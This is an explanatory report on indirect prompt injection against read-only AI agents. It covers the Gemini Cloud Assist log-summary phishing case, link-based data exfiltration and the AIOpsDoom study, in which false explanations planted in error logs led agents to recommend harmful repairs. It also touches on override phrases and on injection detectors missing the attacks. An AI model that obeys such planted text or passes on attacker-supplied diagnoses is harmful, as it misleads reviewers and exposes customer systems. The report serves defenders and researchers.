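# Prompt injection in read-only AI agents through documentation, logs, diagnostic output and retrieved text

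## What a read-only agent is and how poisoned text reaches it

A read-only agent is an AI system that can query data and propose actions but has no permission to change the systems it examines. Companies use such agents to look for the cause of an outage, sort security alerts and answer questions from internal documents. The agent's output is a proposal (a diagnosis, a summary, a label or a recommended action), and a person, the reviewer, reads it and decides whether to act on it. The agent can't delete a database or restart a server, but outsiders write much of what it reads. Customers file tickets, volunteers edit documentation, and anyone who visits a website leaves a line in its logs. A passage that an attacker plants in any of these can change the proposal, waste the reviewer's time or expose data that the attacker has no right to see.

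### The agent loop

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model cannot query anything by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". Engineers also call that software a harness. In a read-only agent, the tools are queries, such as searching logs, opening a file or listing the running processes.

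The agent works in a loop. A person or an automatic alert gives it a task, such as explaining why a shop's checkout page keeps failing. The harness places the task in the model's input, after the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a request to call a tool or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the query, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again on the entire input. This may happen several times before the model writes its proposal.

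The weakness lies in the step that adds the result. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The operator's instructions, the engineer's question and a line from a log reach the model as one stream, and nothing in it reliably separates what the model should obey from what it should only examine.

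Developers put tags around each part of a model's input to mark who wrote it, but the tags are more tokens in the same stream. In work that Willison discussed in June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models seem to give the style of a passage more weight than its tag. When a user's message imitated the way a model writes its private reasoning, gpt-oss-20b could produce material it had been trained to refuse. That is a small open-weight model from August 2025, and the deceptive text came from the user, so the experiment is limited evidence of how often a log line would fool a model of December 2026. It does show why a label reading "this is only data" is a weak barrier.

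Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which parameterised queries have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database to run. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the data, so the database engine can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that language models don't allow this separation, because inside the model nothing distinguishes instructions from data and there is "only ever 'next token'".

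In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads to change what the model does. Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on test applications they had built and on real systems such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. They argued that once an application feeds a model whatever text it retrieves, an attacker can affect the application's users without direct access to the application.

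The NCSC article illustrates the attack with a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The tool only reads and scores CVs and changes no other system, but the attack still gets the candidate an interview.

### Three arrangements that go by the name "read-only"

Strictly, an agent is read-only when it lacks write permission, either because its harness offers no tool that changes anything or because its agent identity (the account and credentials under which it reads) has no right to change anything. The account matters more than the list of tools, because a tool that runs arbitrary commands can write whenever the account behind it can. Real read-only permission does stop some attacks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives the example of phishing emails whose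 hidden prompts cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An agent with no means of downloading can't comply, though it still reads the email and reports on it.

Some operators leave the agent's permissions in place and only tell it not to act. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reported that Amazon's cloud division and the security training body SANS consider such instructions suggestions and say the real control is to deny every action by default. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the same point about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to recover it. The possible damage depended on what the agent was able to do, which a warning in the prompt did not restrict.

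Instructions in the prompt can still offer some protection. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from an email assistant whose prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had followed with Opus 5 by July 2026. A modern model may therefore follow a prohibition thousands of times in a row, but this doesn't prove that it can't break it.

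In the remaining arrangement, the agent proposes an action and a person or another program carries it out. Safety then depends almost entirely on that person or program. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the action. Even an effective gate needs an attentive person. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Approving one command after another probably dulls attention more than reading an occasional diagnosis does, but the result is still evidence against relying on human approval alone.

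*Security threats in agentic systems*, documentation from the code-hosting company GitLab, recommends splitting a code-review agent in two. A reader agent has only reading tools, and its prompt also states that its access is read-only. It passes an analysis to a writer agent, which posts the review as a public comment and never sees the original code. GitLab presents the injection as blocked in its diagram, but concedes that the analysis "may be degraded or broken". That seems too optimistic. The writer posts what the reader hands over, so if planted text gets the reader to copy a password from a file into its analysis, the writer may well publish the password, even though the reader itself never wrote to anything.

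### Who can write what the agent reads

GitLab lists files, issues, comments, merge requests (proposed code changes) and the output of outside tools as places where attackers hide instructions. An agent that investigates faults also reads telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and request traces that a system records about itself. An outsider often chooses part of a record's content, such as a username or browser identifier, which makes that part a tainted field. People tend to trust telemetry anyway, because their own machines produced it.

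| Input | Who can write to it | What access that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Maintainers, contributors, and the owners of any outside pages the agent opens | An accepted contribution or a wiki account; for an outside page, control of that page |
| Logs | Anyone whose request or login attempt the system records | For a public service, only the ability to send a request |
| Error reports | Anyone who can cause an error with input of their choosing, and on some services anyone who can submit a report directly | A failing request, or a submission key that the public web page often contains |
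| Command output | Whoever named the files, processes or network records that the command lists, or runs the remote server that answers it | An upload form, a low-privilege account, or ownership of a domain |
| Tickets | Customers and staff, and on public projects any registered user | An email to the support address or a free account |
| Retrieved passages (text that a search step selects and adds to the model's input) | Anyone who can write to any document that the search covers | Whatever the least protected of those documents requires |

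A harmless case shows the route from start to finish. A hobbyist writes a web browser at home and visits a shop with it. Every browser sends an identifier with each request, and the sender can put any text there. The shop's server can't make sense of this one, returns an error and writes a line to its log:

`14:02:11 203.0.113.7 "GET /checkout" 500 "TeapotBrowser/0.1 (built in a kitchen)"`

The server supplied the time and the error code, 500. The hobbyist's software supplied the identifier and the page address, so both fields are tainted. Later, an engineer asks the agent why checkouts are failing. The agent calls its log-search tool for recent errors, the tool returns this line along with a few dozen others, and the harness adds them all to the model's input. That input now contains both the operator's instructions and the words "built in a kitchen". The person who chose those words has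 no account with the shop and did not break into any system.

A good agent should notice the odd identifier and suggest that the server fails on browsers it doesn't recognise, so an operator who removes the field for safety also removes the evidence for that diagnosis. An attacker can put different words in the same field, which is roughly how Google's Gemini Cloud Assist came to produce a log summary containing an attacker's link. Poisoned input is any text or data that an attacker places to influence the agent, and a false statement about the cause of an error can work as well as a command.

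### What the attacker gains

One harm is a distorted proposal, in which the agent names the wrong cause, overlooks an intrusion, or recommends a repair that makes matters worse once a person carries it out. Another is wasted review capacity, the number of proposals that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. An attacker who can generate convincing false alarms uses up that capacity. Jarmak, writing about large software organisations, notes that it was scarce even before agents began producing changes for people to check. The third harm is leaked data, which depends on what the agent's identity can access.

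The leaks are an example of what security engineers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using a privilege the attacker lacks. The hobbyist can't read the shop's logs, but can write text that the agent will read, and the agent has access to the logs. David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit the damage that confusion can cause.

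The same article cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. The rule works well for an assistant that sorts email but is awkward for an agent that diagnoses faults. The agent would lose access to the logs as soon as it read a line that a stranger had influenced, and such lines are often the ones it needs.

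An agent can leak data when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry data off. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing write permission removes none of the three. Access to private data is usually the reason for having the agent. Each row of the table is a route for untrusted content. Willison points out that a tool can pass information to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or providing a link for someone to click. Such a web request looks like reading, but the requested address can contain the stolen data.

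Ayush Paul demonstrated this in July 2026 against Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had anticipated the problem and limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages already fetched. Paul exploited the last of these by setting up a site with branching links, one for each letter, and text that got the model to spell out the user's details by following them. As Willison describes, the site's owner could read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. Anthropic has since closed the gap. The attack applies fully to read-only agents that can browse, because every step was a read.

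GitLab's documentation also uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" but defines the last part as autonomous action without approval, with sending data out as one example. A team using that definition could easily conclude that adding a reviewer removes the last part, but under Willison's definition the reviewer may supply it by clicking the link.

### Whether anyone can prevent it

The latest official position is that prompt injection cannot be fixed. By September 2026, iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* had reported this view from the Australian agency, along with its advice to rely on controls in the harness. Nine months earlier, David C of the NCSC had written a little more cautiously that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated" and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The summary of *Adversarial Machine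 Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST dated 9 November, refers to mitigating attacks and managing their consequences. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

Models have still become much harder to attack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in July 2026, and none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. All three ran in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks the agent's actions and can block them. It is uncertain how much of this protection a read-only agent would have, because part of it came from checking actions, and a false diagnosis involves no action to block.

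In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked, by his account, 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran code that quietly loaded a malicious file from it. Willison acknowledged, after a reader objected, that the model had followed no malicious instruction. Rehberger had arranged the surroundings so that an ordinary step did the harm. An agent that cannot run code is safe from that particular attack, but an attacker can do much the same to an agent that only reads by writing false entries into a log.

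## Gemini Cloud Assist: a log summary that carried an attacker's link

Gemini Cloud Assist is an AI assistant in the web console where Google's cloud customers manage their servers, databases and logs. Among other things, it explains log entries, which are often long and hard to read. In December 2024 Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, showed that a stranger could insert text into these explanations by sending one web request to a customer's public service. The feature he attacked only read and explained log entries, so the result applies directly to read-only agents. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, published in September 2025, gives the fullest account.

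### From a web request to a phishing link

Matan attacked a mock victim who ran a Cloud Function, a small program that Google's cloud starts whenever a request reaches its web address. He sent the function a request with instructions for Gemini in the User-Agent header, the same field that carried the hobbyist's "TeapotBrowser". He needed no account or password. Google's platform recorded the request, including the header's text, in Cloud Logging, its log storage service.

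Acting as the victim, Matan then opened the log viewer and used its Gemini feature, which customers could start with a button named "Explain this log entry". The button sends the entry's text to Gemini with a request to summarise it, according to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*. The summary included Matan's message, with a link to what SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* called a Google phishing page. In Tenable's video of the attack, the attacker obtains the victim's credentials.

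The planted text also exploited the format of the log. Cloud Logging stores each entry as a set of named fields, with punctuation marking the end of each field. Matan began his text with the punctuation that closes the User-Agent field, so that his instructions seemed to be outside the log entry. Tenable says he did this so that Gemini would read them as instructions rather than log content. SQL injection uses the same technique. Escaping the punctuation (marking it as ordinary text) would probably have made this attack harder but not impossible, since a language model doesn't keep fields separate the way a database does.

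Tenable reports no success rate and doesn't name the version of Gemini. The model was in service two years ago, before Google described its hardening of Gemini 2.5 in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025). The demonstration shows that a route existed from a public web address to an engineer's screen, but it gives little idea of how often a current model would follow injected instructions.

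An attentive user could have caught the attack by reading the instructions in the log entry, but the assistant's panel truncated the prompt, and the user had to open "Additional prompt details" to see the rest. Few would have looked, because people ask for an explanation to avoid reading the raw entry. The link also appeared in Google's own console, in an answer from Google's assistant. An engineer who works there all day probably signs in to Google so often that another sign-in page would raise little suspicion.

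According to Tenable, any question that led Gemini to search the logs could trigger the attack, even if the user did not select the poisoned entry. In Tenable's examples, one user asks Gemini to investigate a problem with a service, and another asks why an app works for them but fails for some other people. Engineers ask such questions whenever something breaks. An attacker could make the attack more likely to succeed by sending requests that fail, since an assistant would look for the log entries they produce.

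Tenable names ten Google Cloud services through which an outsider could plant text in this way, including load balancing and file storage. The outsider only needs to reach the service over the network. Even a request refused for lack of permission can leave a log entry. An attacker could therefore send the same text to every public address in Google's cloud and wait for somebody to ask Gemini about their logs.

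Matan also examined Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Copilot. In the abstract of his July 2025 talk, *Read Between The Logs*, he wrote that it did not yet seem "mature enough" to be open to this kind of attack. If Azure Copilot was safe only because it did less with logs, it would lose that protection as Microsoft improved it.

### The data leak that Tenable thought possible

Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link against Cloud Assist. It also described a more serious attack, in which the attacker plants text instructing Gemini to list the customer's publicly reachable resources, or the mistakes in the customer's permission settings, and to include the list in the address of a link. If the user clicks the link, the attacker receives the list. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query the customer's resources. Such a list could help someone plan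 a break-in even if it contained no customer records.

Google's documentation makes the scenario plausible for the chat panel. The May 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist overview* lists the customer's cloud resource inventory among the assistant's data sources. According to Google Cloud's access requirements, the assistant also has the same permissions as the person asking. If an administrator asked an innocent question, the planted text could therefore have directed the assistant to anything that administrator can see. The chat panel had all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", with the clickable link as the means of sending data out.

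The button is a weaker route. Google Cloud states in its current documentation that it sends Gemini only the text of the chosen entry, without context from other entries or resources. If that was already true in December 2024, a poisoned entry could have put a phishing link in the summary but probably couldn't have filled the link with a list of the customer's resources. However, the documentation covers only what Google puts in the prompt, and the model may still have been able to look up other data if told to. Nobody has published a test of either route.

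Tenable's shorter notice, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, also lists unauthorised actions and elevated access as potential outcomes, but doesn't demonstrate them. Google Cloud says the chat assistant now needs a user's explicit consent before it changes anything. The leak would involve no changes, so the risk also applies to read-only agents.

### Disclosure and fix

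Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google acknowledged the report the same day, confirmed the flaw on 2 January 2025 and paid a bounty on 6 February. On 5 March, 76 days after the report, Google told Tenable it had fixed the flaw, and on 13 March it explained how. Tenable published its notice on 19 March and rated the risk "Medium". Matan gave his talk on 1 July. The blog post that drew press attention came on 30 September, almost seven months after the fix, and presented the flaw with two others in Gemini.

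Google's fix was to stop displaying working links in log summaries. Previously, a summary could show a harmless-looking word that led to any address when clicked. Now the user sees the link's raw notation, with the word in square brackets and the full address beside it, and has to copy the address to visit it. This also makes the leak that Tenable described less likely to succeed, because the victim would have to copy an address that visibly contained their own data.

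This was a sensible choice because it works whether or not the model is fooled, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the next attacker's wording. Users also lose little, since a log summary seldom needs a clickable link.

However, the planted text still reaches the model, and the model can still repeat it. An attacker could try to distort the diagnosis or make the summary include a telephone number for "support". Researchers have since measured how often planted log text misleads security assistants, and a later section describes their results. Tenable does not report repeating its attack after the fix.

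The scope of the fix is also uncertain. Google told Tenable that the change covers "all log summarization responses". A chat answer about a failing service may draw on logs without being a log summary in that sense, and chat questions were one of the two ways to trigger the attack. Tenable also warned that attackers could plant text elsewhere, such as in the metadata attached to cloud resources, and an answer based on metadata isn't a log summary.

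Blocking links also doesn't stop leaks through web requests, the method Ayush Paul later used against Claude. In another part of the same research, Tenable got Gemini's browsing tool to send a mock user's saved information to Tenable's server through a web request. Google says it now prevents this when the instructions come from planted text.

### What Google has changed since

Most of what Google has published about defending Gemini against prompt injection concerns other products. The layers it announced in June 2025 include markers around untrusted text and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. The Hacker News (2025) also lists the removal of suspicious web addresses and a filter that blocks outside images, both of which would have been directly relevant to Matan's link. Google said the announcement covered the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, its office software.

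Adam Gavish of Google's security team described later work on the Workspace defences in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), and wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Cloud Assist may benefit from the training that makes Gemini models more resistant, if it runs on those models. But filters belong to particular applications, and neither announcement mentions Cloud Assist.

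Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* list no defence against prompt injection between January and early August 2026. The closest entry is from 4 August, when Google added support for Cloud Assist inside its network perimeters, which restrict how data moves between a customer's cloud services and the outside. Google Cloud recommends such perimeters in its advice on prompt injection through cloud data, which it wrote mainly for coding agents. The perimeters can limit some leaks, but they don't check whether a summary is true.

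Since April 2026 Google has let selected customers connect other AI agents to Cloud Assist through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Cloud Assist remote MCP server*, customers can choose to have Model Armor, Google's screening service, inspect and block what passes over this connection. The sample command on that page includes filters for malicious addresses and dangerous content but none for prompt injection, so a customer who copies it should check that setting separately. Google also warns that Model Armor records everything it inspects when its own logging is turned on. That could put an attacker's text back into the logs that the agent reads.

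The assistant has since gained more ways to take in text. By August 2026 Google had renamed the explanation button "Investigate log", and the chat panel now by default uses whatever is on the customer's current console page as context. An engineer with a poisoned log entry on the screen might therefore send it to Gemini while asking about something else.

The larger change is Proactive Mode, which Google introduced as a limited preview in April 2026. It lets Cloud Assist investigate alerts and unexpected costs in the background without a user asking. Cloud Assist does this under its own agent identity, which by default can read telemetry but not the contents of databases or storage. Google Cloud doesn't support these investigations for alerts based on log content, so an attacker can't start one just by writing a suspicious line to a log. An attacker might still be able to start one by causing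 enough failed requests to trigger an error-rate alert, which would give the agent reason to read the logs of those requests.

The separate identity is an improvement on the chat panel because a poisoned entry in a background investigation can reach only what an administrator has granted to the agent, whereas in chat it can reach whatever the person asking can see. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode*, each finding also has citations that link to the alert or log entry behind it. A reviewer who opens these links can find the evidence more easily than when it was behind "Additional prompt details".

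The assistant's output now also goes to other programs. Glama's *Gemini Cloud Assist MCP server*, a November 2026 copy of Google's instructions, describes Cloud Operator, an agent that coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex can call to investigate incidents. The coding agent receives the answer and may have permission to edit files, so text from a stranger's web request could pass through the investigation to an agent that can act on it.

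Customers can also connect Proactive Mode's finished investigations to other software, and Google Cloud gives chat notifications and "automated remediations" as examples. A notification still goes to a person, though a chat program that makes every web address clickable could undo the March 2025 fix. With automated remediation, a script may act on the diagnosis before anyone has read it.

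## AIOpsDoom: error logs that suggest the wrong repair

AIOpsDoom is an attack tool that plants false explanations in a system's error logs, so that an AI agent investigating the errors recommends a repair that helps the attacker. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested it on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. The agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Google could blunt Matan's attack on Gemini Cloud Assist by no longer displaying working links, but a filter on links would not stop AIOpsDoom, because it changes the diagnosis itself.

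AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations", is software that detects faults, finds their causes and sometimes repairs them. The newer products are agents built on language models. Some carry out repairs themselves, while others give an on-call engineer a diagnosis and a recommended repair. The researchers designed the attack for both kinds, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one the target uses.

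### How the attack works

The attacker starts as an ordinary visitor to a website, with no special access and no knowledge of which model the agent runs on or what the site records. The attack only requires the site to copy some text from visitors into its telemetry, as almost every web service does.

In the first stage, the attacker surveys the target's public interface. A port scan shows which network services the target runs, and often their versions. The attacker uses this to choose a harmful repair, such as downgrading the web server to an old version with a known security hole. A language model (GPT-4.1 in the study) then writes a false explanation to justify it. Meanwhile, a crawler collects the kinds of request the site accepts, such as logins and searches.

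In the second stage, AIOpsDoom sends malformed versions of these requests, with the false explanation in every field that it can safely alter. It does this to cause errors, because developers tend to log the input behind a failed request so they can see why it failed. In one example, the tool asked a social network to follow a nonexistent user and gave the false explanation as the username. The server logged that no such user was registered and included the entire username in the log entry. The tool also requests nonexistent pages with the false explanation in their addresses, in case the server records nothing else.

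Many of these requests leave no usable trace. On a test online shop, the tool produced only 5.5 tainted log entries or other records per hundred requests. But requests take almost no effort to send, and the attack on the shop still succeeded in 92% of trials. The tool also sends its requests in random order. Agents often read only the most recent telemetry, and shuffling makes them more likely to see each kind of tainted record.

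The third stage is to start the agent. In the main experiment, an alert activated the agent when the application returned more than 100 errors within a minute. Since the malformed requests produced errors, the attacker could use them to plant the text and start the agent at the same time.

The attacker then waits for the agent to query the telemetry, read the planted text and propose a repair. If somebody carries out the repair, the attacker can exploit the weakness it creates.

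### A false cause with a matching repair

The researchers call their technique adversarial reward-hacking. The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a repair that would make sense if that cause were real. One text said the errors came from an incompatibility between the web server and the database, and recommended an older version of the server. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which tries to replace the agent's task, the planted text offers a quick way to finish the task the agent already has.

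The name comes from reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In an interview on CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it collects. It could drop the dust and pick it up again, scoring well while the floor stayed dirty. The name fits AIOpsDoom only loosely, because the agent is misled by false information and nobody scores it during an investigation.

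In an extended version of the paper, released in August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues explain that the tool also attaches short labels presenting the tip as a solution or as a hint from a person. They found the labels particularly helpful against GPT-4.1 and reasoning models but published no comparison of results with and without them, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from the false explanation alone. A label that claims a person's authority is closer to ordinary prompt injection than the researchers suggest.

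The extended version includes an agent's written reasoning from before and after it read a poisoned log. Before reading it, the agent noted that the metrics showed no clear anomaly in network errors, dropped packets or memory use, and decided to check the web server's log next. After reading the log, it wrote that it had found the root cause and that "a mitigation strategy has been suggested", and went straight to submitting its answer. Its reasoning did not address who had suggested the strategy, or why advice about the web server would appear in a log of failed requests.

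### The experiment and how the researchers scored it

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of test applications and agents for research on IT operations. They tested a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a hotel booking site (HotelReservation), each made up of many small services, as large commercial sites often are. They used two types of agent: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash, which adds supervision of the workflow and can take past failures into account. Each ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Both models are much less capable than those of December 2026.

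The attacker had three possible aims. One was to have the operators add a malicious software repository, from which the system would then install the attacker's code. Another was to cause a downgrade to a version with known security flaws. The third was to weaken the configuration, for instance by making health checks (automatic tests of whether a service is working) use unencrypted HTTP instead of HTTPS. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of three applications, two agent types, two models and three aims five times, for 180 trials. They reset the application before every trial.

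A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked whether each proposal matched that repair, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 comparisons they reviewed by hand. The agents could run shell commands, so they were not read-only. But the 90% counts only what they recommended, not what they changed, so it also applies to agents that can only recommend.

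Removing an agent's write permission would have stopped it from making the repair itself, but the engineer would still have received the same bad advice. Accounts of the study can obscure this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the attack steered agents into "compromising their own clusters", and the researchers who ran the study sometimes write of agents executing the repair, so a reader could easily conclude that removing write permission would have prevented the result.

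The attack might work less than 90% of the time during a genuine outage. In the tests, the only thing wrong was the attacker's flood of bad requests, so the agent never saw evidence of a real fault in the applications that might have competed with the planted explanation.

Second, the scoring favored the attacker. o4-mini was prompted to judge only whether the attacker's repair aligned with what the agent had suggested, and some proposals also included a safe option. In one example, the agent recommended either moving the health checks to HTTP or configuring the server to support the required encryption. Such a proposal could count as a success for the attacker, although a reviewer might well choose the second option.

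### Results and failures

The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials. Adding up the individual results in the extended version gives the following totals for each application and model:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The researchers concluded from this that more advanced models are safer, but most of the difference comes from the hotel site, where the planted text often arrived garbled. In what they considered the strongest setup, the Flash agent with GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 82% of trials.

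On that site, outsiders could influence only the traces, which recorded the web addresses of requests. These addresses can't contain spaces or certain punctuation marks, so software replaces them with codes such as "%20" for a space. A planted sentence became a long string of words and codes, which the agents sometimes ignored. The attack still succeeded in 49 of 60 trials there, so this encoding isn't a reliable defence.

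On the other two sites, GPT-4.1 recommended the harmful repair in 55 of 60 trials, compared with 58 of 60 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was clearly better at disregarding garbled text but only slightly better, if at all, at resisting text that arrived intact. This is only weak evidence that newer models will solve the problem. Current models may do much better, but Pasquini and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1.

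Some attacks failed because the agent never opened a tainted entry. The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent could finish its investigation using only that. In other failed trials, the agent recognised the attack, or read the tainted text and gave it little weight.

The downgrade succeeded most often of the three repairs, at 93% against 88% for each of the others. The researchers suggest this is because it looks most like an ordinary response to an incident. The difference is only three trials out of 60, so it may be chance, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to reviewers too. Engineers often undo a recent change when something breaks, while an unfamiliar software repository is more likely to make them stop and check.

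The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injection phrasings, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They tested each one three times on the social network, using the ReAct agent with GPT-4o, a combination in which the false explanations had worked in all 15 trials. None of the phrasings succeeded, even though the researchers had turned off the model's external safeguards. In just over half of the attempts, the agent identified the text as malicious, and in one example it recommended limiting requests from the suspicious addresses. In most of the other attempts, it ignored the text and gave an unrelated diagnosis.

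The standard phrasings came with the same kind of harmful repair, so the way the text presented the repair seems to have made the difference. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because several of the phrasings were written for chatbots and asked the model to help with a novel or a role-playing game, which would look absurd in a server log. Better-written orders might have worked more often. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, also found that direct orders in logs failed every time when a model had to classify the entries, but Matan's direct orders worked on Gemini in December 2024.

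### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often added details that made the attacker's false explanation more plausible. In one trial the false cause was the web server's lack of support for the current encryption. The agent looked up the exact name and version of the server software, which weren't in the planted text, and included them in its diagnosis. Other agents connected the false cause to a recent restart of the server, or named the service where the errors had appeared. One blamed the shop's proxy (the program that passes requests on to the other services) and cited errors in the checkout and front-end logs as evidence. Those errors may well have been in the logs, but the application had no faulty proxy.

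Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make a false diagnosis more credible, both to people and to models that check an agent's work. This seems right, because a reviewer in a hurry will probably check what is easy to check, such as whether the server runs that version. After confirming that it does, the reviewer may trust the rest of the diagnosis, including the claim that the version caused the errors, which takes much longer to test.

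The researchers add that the details are not publicly available, which would make them look like proof of inside knowledge. That is doubtful for the server version, which an outsider could have found. The attacker's own text in another test in the extended paper includes the same server version, and the method for writing these texts starts with a port scan. This makes little difference to the reviewer, since the detail is correct either way.

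An expert could also notice flaws in some of the false diagnoses. Several blamed an encryption mismatch for "page not found" errors, but when a browser and a server can't agree on encryption, the connection normally fails before the browser can request a page. A reviewer who opened the log entry behind a diagnosis would also see that the explanation came from a failed request, perhaps from its username.

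Neither the conference paper nor the extended version tested whether engineers who read the false diagnoses would act on them, so the effect of the added details on people remains a reasonable guess. On CyberWire, Pasquini recommended that a person confirm any high-stakes operation. This is sensible, but if he and his colleagues are right about the added details, that person will sometimes approve the attacker's repair.

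At least one commercial product, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) from Amazon's cloud division, now depends on this kind of approval. It investigates incidents and proposes an exact operation, the resource to change and the steps to reverse the change, but runs nothing until a person approves. Precise proposals help reviewers, but they would also surround a false diagnosis with accurate details. The reversal steps would help less than they seem to, because restoring the newer version of a server does not remove an intruder who already broke in through the old one. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this product.

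### Why injection detectors missed it

An injection detector is a separate classifier that scans text for signs of prompt injection. The researchers tested three: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel, an academic method that trains a language model to recognise injections. Each detector examined every line the system returned to the agent. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text.

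The extended version offers two explanations. The detectors look for text that tries to give a model a new task, which a false diagnosis doesn't do. Their developers also trained them mainly on ordinary prose, which differs a lot from log entries. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini add that the detectors miss the attack because it is too different from those in their training, not because they are broken.

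Training a detector on logs could help with the second problem, because it might learn that a username shouldn't contain repair advice. The first problem is harder because a true error message can also name a cause and recommend a new version. Telling it from a false one may require information about the system that the detector doesn't have.

In an older security guide for its agent, AWS lists classifiers that detect prompt injection among its protections. That agent was almost read-only, since the only changes its tools could make were to open tickets and support cases. AWS also tells customers to make sure that all connected data sources contain trusted data, which is hardly possible for the logs of a public website because they include text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter, AIOpsShield, that removes this text before the agent reads the telemetry.

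### Agents that start on an alert, a ticket or a schedule

The attack also worked when failed logins, rather than a flood of missing pages, triggered the agent. In a further test on the social network, the alert went off after 30 failed logins within a minute, and the planted text blamed the web server for the failures. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 recommended the attacker's repair in all ten trials. The kind of alert therefore seems to matter little, provided that the attacker can cause it and write an explanation that fits.

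An attacker who can file a support ticket has even more control, because the ticket determines when the agent investigates and what problem it looks for. The researchers describe this possibility but report no separate test of it.

Other agents look for problems on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. An attacker can't choose when such an agent starts, but can fill the telemetry with errors and wait. The researchers tested this with the Flash agent and GPT-4.1 on all three applications, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. When an alert started the agent in the same setup, the attack succeeded in 12 of 15 trials for the malicious repository and 13 of 15 for the downgrade. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of these repairs the scheduled test used, but either way the difference is too small to suggest that running on a schedule protects an agent.

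Commercial agents also start automatically. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, tickets and alarms from connected systems can start an investigation. Alerts can do the same in Google's Proactive Mode. AIOpsDoom shows that an attacker can start an agent by triggering an error-rate alert, at least with research agents.

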